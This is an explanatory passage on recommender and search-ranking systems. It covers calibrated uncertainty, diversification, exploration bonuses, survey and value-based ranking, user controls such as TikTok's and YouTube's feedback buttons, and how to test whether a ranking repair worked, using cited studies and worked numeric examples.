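time to answer < (1 − p) × time lost to a wrong guess

An engine that overestimates *p* will ask too rarely, so this rule needs calibrated probabilities.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which asking people about their preferences helped most when a system couldn't reliably infer them. It also notes that people often struggle to put their needs into words. It is harder to explain what you want from an evening's viewing than to choose between two websites.

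Their alternative is to have a language model infer people's motives from their behavior. They tested it on a personal assistant rather than a ranking system, with 12 people who let the software observe their computer use for at least four days. The assistant's suggestions addressed the participants' needs significantly better when it used the inferred motives. An operator using this approach would avoid interrupting users but would have to collect far more private data about them.

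### What a second result adds

A page of search results can show more than one guess. If the engine puts CNN first and CCN second, 600 of the 1,000 searchers find the right site in first place, and the other 400 find it one line down, which probably takes less time than answering a question. A voice assistant that reads out a single answer can't do this, so there is a stronger case for having it ask.

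When people want information instead of a particular site, the second slot could also hold another page about the main meaning. Suppose each page about the meaning the searcher intended has a 70 percent chance of satisfying them, independently of the others. The table shows the share of searchers who find a satisfying page in the top two.

| Share who want the main meaning | Two pages about the main meaning | One page about each meaning |
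|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 70% |
| 77% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% |

In this example, varied results are therefore better until about 77 percent of searchers intend the main meaning. Above that share, the majority loses more from variety than the minority gains. The operator needs a good estimate of how many people intend each meaning, but no new data about the individual searcher.

### Exploring items with little data

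Varying the results by meaning doesn't help if there is too little data to show whether people like an item. In the earlier feedback loop, item B stayed at 8 clicks from 100 showings because the system kept showing item A. A common form of exploration adds an uncertainty bonus to each item's estimated click rate. The table uses a bonus of two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

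| Item | Clicks and showings | Estimated rate | Standard error | Rate plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 of 1,100 | 10.2% | 0.9 points | 12.0% |
| B | 8 of 100 | 8.0% | 2.7 points | 13.4% |

B now ranks first, so the system collects new data on it. If B's true rate is 10 percent, like A's, showing B loses no clicks on average. If B's true rate is only 5 percent, showing it another 100 times yields about five fewer clicks than showing A would. Those showings also lower B's rate plus bonus to about 10 percent, so the system returns to A.

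Part of the burden falls on users, who see some worse items. The operator can reduce it by putting uncertain items lower on the page, but fewer people will notice them there, so the system will learn more slowly.

### Penalizing confident errors in training

Engineers can also use a model's uncertainty while they train it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* with a language model that recommends an item by generating a short code for it. They first train the model to reproduce users' next choices. The model then generates 16 candidates for each case, and the training method rewards or penalizes each one.

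A common method gives a reward of 1 to the item the user chose and 0 to every other item. A wrong item that the model strongly favored therefore counts the same as one it barely considered. Fan and colleagues keep the reward of 1 but divide a total penalty of 1 among the wrong candidates:

penalty for a wrong item = its probability / total probability of all wrong candidates

For example, if three wrong candidates have probabilities of 60, 5 and 5 percent, their penalties are 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07. If each has a probability of 10 percent, each gets a penalty of 0.33. But because the formula only compares wrong candidates with one another, probabilities of 6, 0.5 and 0.5 percent would produce the same penalties as 60, 5 and 5, even though each is a tenth as large.

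In addition, the method gives more weight to cases where the chosen item ranks low among the candidates or is missing from them. It also trains the model to give a separate confidence score, which should be highest for the chosen item and lowest for items whose codes have nothing in common with that item's. The table shows how often the user's next item appeared in the top ten.

| Training method | Office products | Industrial products | Yelp businesses |
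|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 15.6% | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 14.9% | 13.0% | 4.1% |
| Confidence-based penalties | 15.2% | 13.4% | 4.2% |
| Penalties and extra weight on hard cases | 15.8% | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| All three parts | 16.0% | 13.9% | 4.7% |

The confidence-based penalties did better than the usual reward, but alone they were no real improvement on the first stage. All three parts together raised the hit rate by 0.15 to 0.5 percentage points. This modest gain requires a second stage of training in which the model generates 16 candidates for every case.

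### Withholding or widening a recommendation

Fan and colleagues also used the model's confidence score to decide how much to show. On the office products data, ranking quality rose steadily as they withheld more low-confidence lists. Removing low-confidence items from the ends of lists raised the share of correct items. These measures don't count what users lose when the system withholds a good list.

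Withholding a weak recommendation works well for notifications, because the service can wait until it has something better to send. It works less well on a shop's home page, because an empty space can't lead to a sale.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) applies *conformal risk control* to unwanted recommendations. This technique uses past cases to set a cut-off that keeps the expected error rate below a chosen limit, such as 2 percent. The guarantee depends on future cases resembling past ones and on the records showing which items were unwanted. In the paper's data from the Chinese video service Kuaishou, only about 29 percent of users gave negative feedback on any video, although the average user watched 7,417, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that people wanted what they saw.

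If the page has to show something, the operator can offer a more varied list instead. Suppose a new user likes one of five genres, each equally likely. A list of ten films from one genre has an 80 percent chance of containing nothing suitable, while a list with two films from each genre always contains two suitable ones. Both lists average two suitable films, but the mixed list avoids complete failures and gives the system a chance to learn which genre the user likes. Users with known tastes would get fewer suitable films from the same mixture.

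### Adding survey answers to the score

When the objective is at fault, the operator can train a model to predict how users would answer a survey, then add that prediction to the score. In the earlier Explore example with a weight of 1 on likes, an ordinary post scored 0.13 and a sensational one 0.22. Suppose a survey model predicts that 60 percent of viewers would call the ordinary post worth their time, compared with 30 percent for the sensational one. With a weight of 0.5 on this prediction, the scores become 0.43 and 0.37. The ordinary post ranks higher at any weight above 0.3.

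If the operator has few survey answers, the model may predict about 45 percent for both posts. Then no weight, however large, would change their order. A service that surveys 10,000 people a day and gets answers from 5 percent collects only 500 labels, while it may record millions of clicks.

The evidence that companies have shared comes mainly from the workshop that Milli and colleagues cited. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarizes its conclusions. The 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms, spent eight hours refining 20 propositions based on public information and personal experience. They thought that signals other than engagement could improve results for both platforms and society, but that poor or scarce data and complex trade-offs made these signals hard to use at scale. Their agreement reflects practical experience,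 but it doesn't show how large the gains were.

Ranking by survey answers may reduce clicks or viewing time. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators usually choose how much weight to give each signal by experiment. If the experiment is short and measures only engagement, they may set the survey weight close to zero even when a higher weight would serve users better.

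### Ranking by a user's own values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let individual users choose which values their feeds should favor, whereas survey models usually learn from many people's answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. Users weight each value from −1 to 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of the ratings. If someone sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 3.

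In the first of two experiments, 141 American users of X saw pairs of feeds made from their own "For You" posts. One feed kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person considered important. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Recognition varied widely between values, with 90 percent for caring and 47 percent for avoiding upsetting others.

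In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who changed more than one. Letting people adjust more sliders did not significantly increase the effort they reported.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then compared X's order with the order of 188 feeds, four for each of the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of posts in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The mean was 0.06, so about 53 percent of pairs were in the same order and 47 percent were reversed.

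The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but a random shuffle would also give a tau near zero. The experiments tested whether people could recognize the value-ranked feed, which doesn't show that they would prefer to use it. Positive weights can also push down posts that express no strong values, such as a train timetable.

Labeling every post with a language model is the main expense, although the same labels can be reused for every user. The method can't add posts that the "For You" feed left out, so it won't help much if retrieval missed what the user wanted.

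### Control by written request

*CTRL-Rec* lets people write requests such as "Movies with inclement weather" and can also change which items the system retrieves. It adds one term to the usual score:

new score = usual score + w × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

The operator chooses *w*, which sets how much the request counts. If a language model had to judge every item, a request covering a million items would take a million judgements. Carroll and colleagues instead trained two embedding models on a language model's judgements, using 220,000 simulated preferences about films. The system computes the item embeddings in advance, so each new request needs only one more embedding. They combined each film's places in two rankings instead of its raw scores, because the scores had very different distributions.

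In a test of the method, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd each spent eight minutes with ordinary genre and decade filters and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences, out of 7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
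| Share of recommended films marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |
| Share already watched | 15% | 5% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the share marked as interesting. Carroll and colleagues describe this as an improvement without a loss of engagement, but a test with 19 people could easily miss a moderate loss. Participants also knew which version they were using, and many film enthusiasts may find it easier than other people to describe what they want. The researchers set *w* at 0.995, which gave the request almost all the influence, so the study doesn't show how well a more even balance would work.

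Each request takes little compute to process, but training the models requires many judgements from a language model. Users also have to know what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of a genre may need exploration to discover it.

### Feedback buttons and tests of them

Most services offer simpler controls, such as a "Not interested" button. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's buttons in a Mozilla study, *Does This Button Work?* Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined the signal the button sent to YouTube. In a placebo group, the button sent nothing.

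Mozilla's *Quantitative study* had 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. Mozilla reported that, compared with the placebo, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of these similar recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent.

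Someone may reject a cooking video because the presenter was annoying, so similar videos aren't always unwanted. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That may justify some of the remaining recommendations, but people who want to avoid a whole topic need another control.

Platforms have since added such controls. In 2025, TikTok introduced sliders that let people see more or less of broad topics, and Instagram began letting people view and edit the topics behind their Reels recommendations. In early 2026, Threads began letting people request a temporary change to their feeds in a public post addressed to "Dear Algo".

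Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's older "Not Interested" button, so their results don't show how well the new sliders work. They copied each automated account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying its recorded network traffic, so they could compare different reactions from accounts with the same history.

In a first test, the researchers used accounts that were already getting cooking videos. When the accounts kept watching these videos, 30.5 percent of the next 200 videos were about cooking. Skipping them lowered the share to 16 percent, and using the button lowered it to 4.75 percent, about the level for an account with no history. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of 15 further runs with cooking, fitness and sports betting.

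The effect did not always last. After 200 videos of rejecting a topic, some accounts started watching it again while their copies continued to reject it. The topic returned significantly more often for the accounts that resumed watching than for their copies in 11 of the 15 runs that used skipping and 5 of the 15 that used the button. This could be a sensible response to a change of interest, but it could also bring betting videos back to someone who watched a few in a weak moment.

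The effect may have been much larger on TikTok because the button was used more, rather than because it is better than YouTube's. The automated accounts rejected every video they recognized as on the topic, while Mozilla's participants who used the button rejected about five videos each over the whole study. Real people may not be so persistent. One participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* had to press "Not interested" several times to undo the effect of watching one long video to the end. Twelve participants said they had stopped using a service or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer fitted their interests.

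Buttons cost little to build, but making them effective may reduce engagement. TikTok's button was hard to find because users had to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

### When the repair doesn't match the cause

More data can make results worse if the system is optimizing for the wrong objective. Suppose a service chooses between a tutorial and a misleading teaser, with the following invented results per 1,000 showings.

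| Video | Clicks | Clicks on a video the person wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 200 | 180 |
| Teaser | 300 | 90 |

With little data, the model sometimes overestimates the tutorial's click rate, so it shows the teaser only 70 percent of the time. On average, 1,000 showings produce 270 clicks, of which 117 are on a video the person wanted. With more data, the model correctly predicts that the teaser gets more clicks and always shows it. Total clicks rise to 300, but wanted clicks fall to 90. An experiment that counted only clicks would show an 11 percent improvement, even though wanted clicks fell by 23 percent.

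Uncertainty-aware training has the same limitation. Fan and colleagues' method treats every item except the user's next recorded choice as wrong, so it can penalize the tutorial when the user clicked the teaser.

Changing the objective can't supply missing information about a new user. Suppose 5 percent of people value opera at 0.9 and everyone else values it at 0.1, while a popular documentary is worth 0.5 to everyone. If the system has no history for a user, even a perfect estimate of average utility gives opera only 0.14, so the documentary ranks first for opera lovers too. Asking new users about their favorite genres would help opera lovers more than switching the objective from clicks to satisfaction.

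If a service has both problems, combining repairs can still be worthwhile. The operator can change the objective first and then collect data that help predict the new target.

### Checking that a repair worked

To check a repair, the operator can randomly assign some users to the new system and keep others on the old one. The operator should assign users rather than single visits, because what someone sees today can change what they do tomorrow. The two systems also need separate training data. If both learn from everyone's clicks, the new system can influence the old one and make the difference between them look smaller.

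The comparison needs a measure of what users wanted that engineers did not use in training, such as users' regret the next day or, in a shop, the share of purchases that customers keep. For an ambiguous query, the operator could ask a sample of searchers which meaning they had in mind.

The operator needs about 1,500 independent answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in unwanted results from 40 to 35 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If only 5 percent of people respond, the operator needs to invite about 30,000 people per group. The operator should also compare the groups' response rates, because a repair that makes unhappy users less likely to answer would appear to work.

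The test has to run long enough for people's habits to change. In the degraded-search experiment, sessions per user moved in the wrong direction for the first three days, and Kaplan and colleagues' accounts show that a rejected topic can return later. Keeping a small group on the old system for several months helps reveal slow effects, but the operator then has to maintain two systems, and that group may keep getting worse results.

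The operator should choose separate measures for side effects before the test starts. Ranking by stated preference can narrow the political views people see, and exploration can give some users far more poor items than the average user gets. Separate results for new users, people with unusual tastes and small creators can show harms that the overall average hides.

Suppose that after eight weeks, unwanted results have fallen from 40 to 35 percent, people return as often as before, and viewing time is down 3 percent. The repair has worked for users, and the operator has to decide whether to accept the lost viewing time. The repair would have failed if unwanted results had stayed at 40 percent, even if viewing time had risen by 3 percent.
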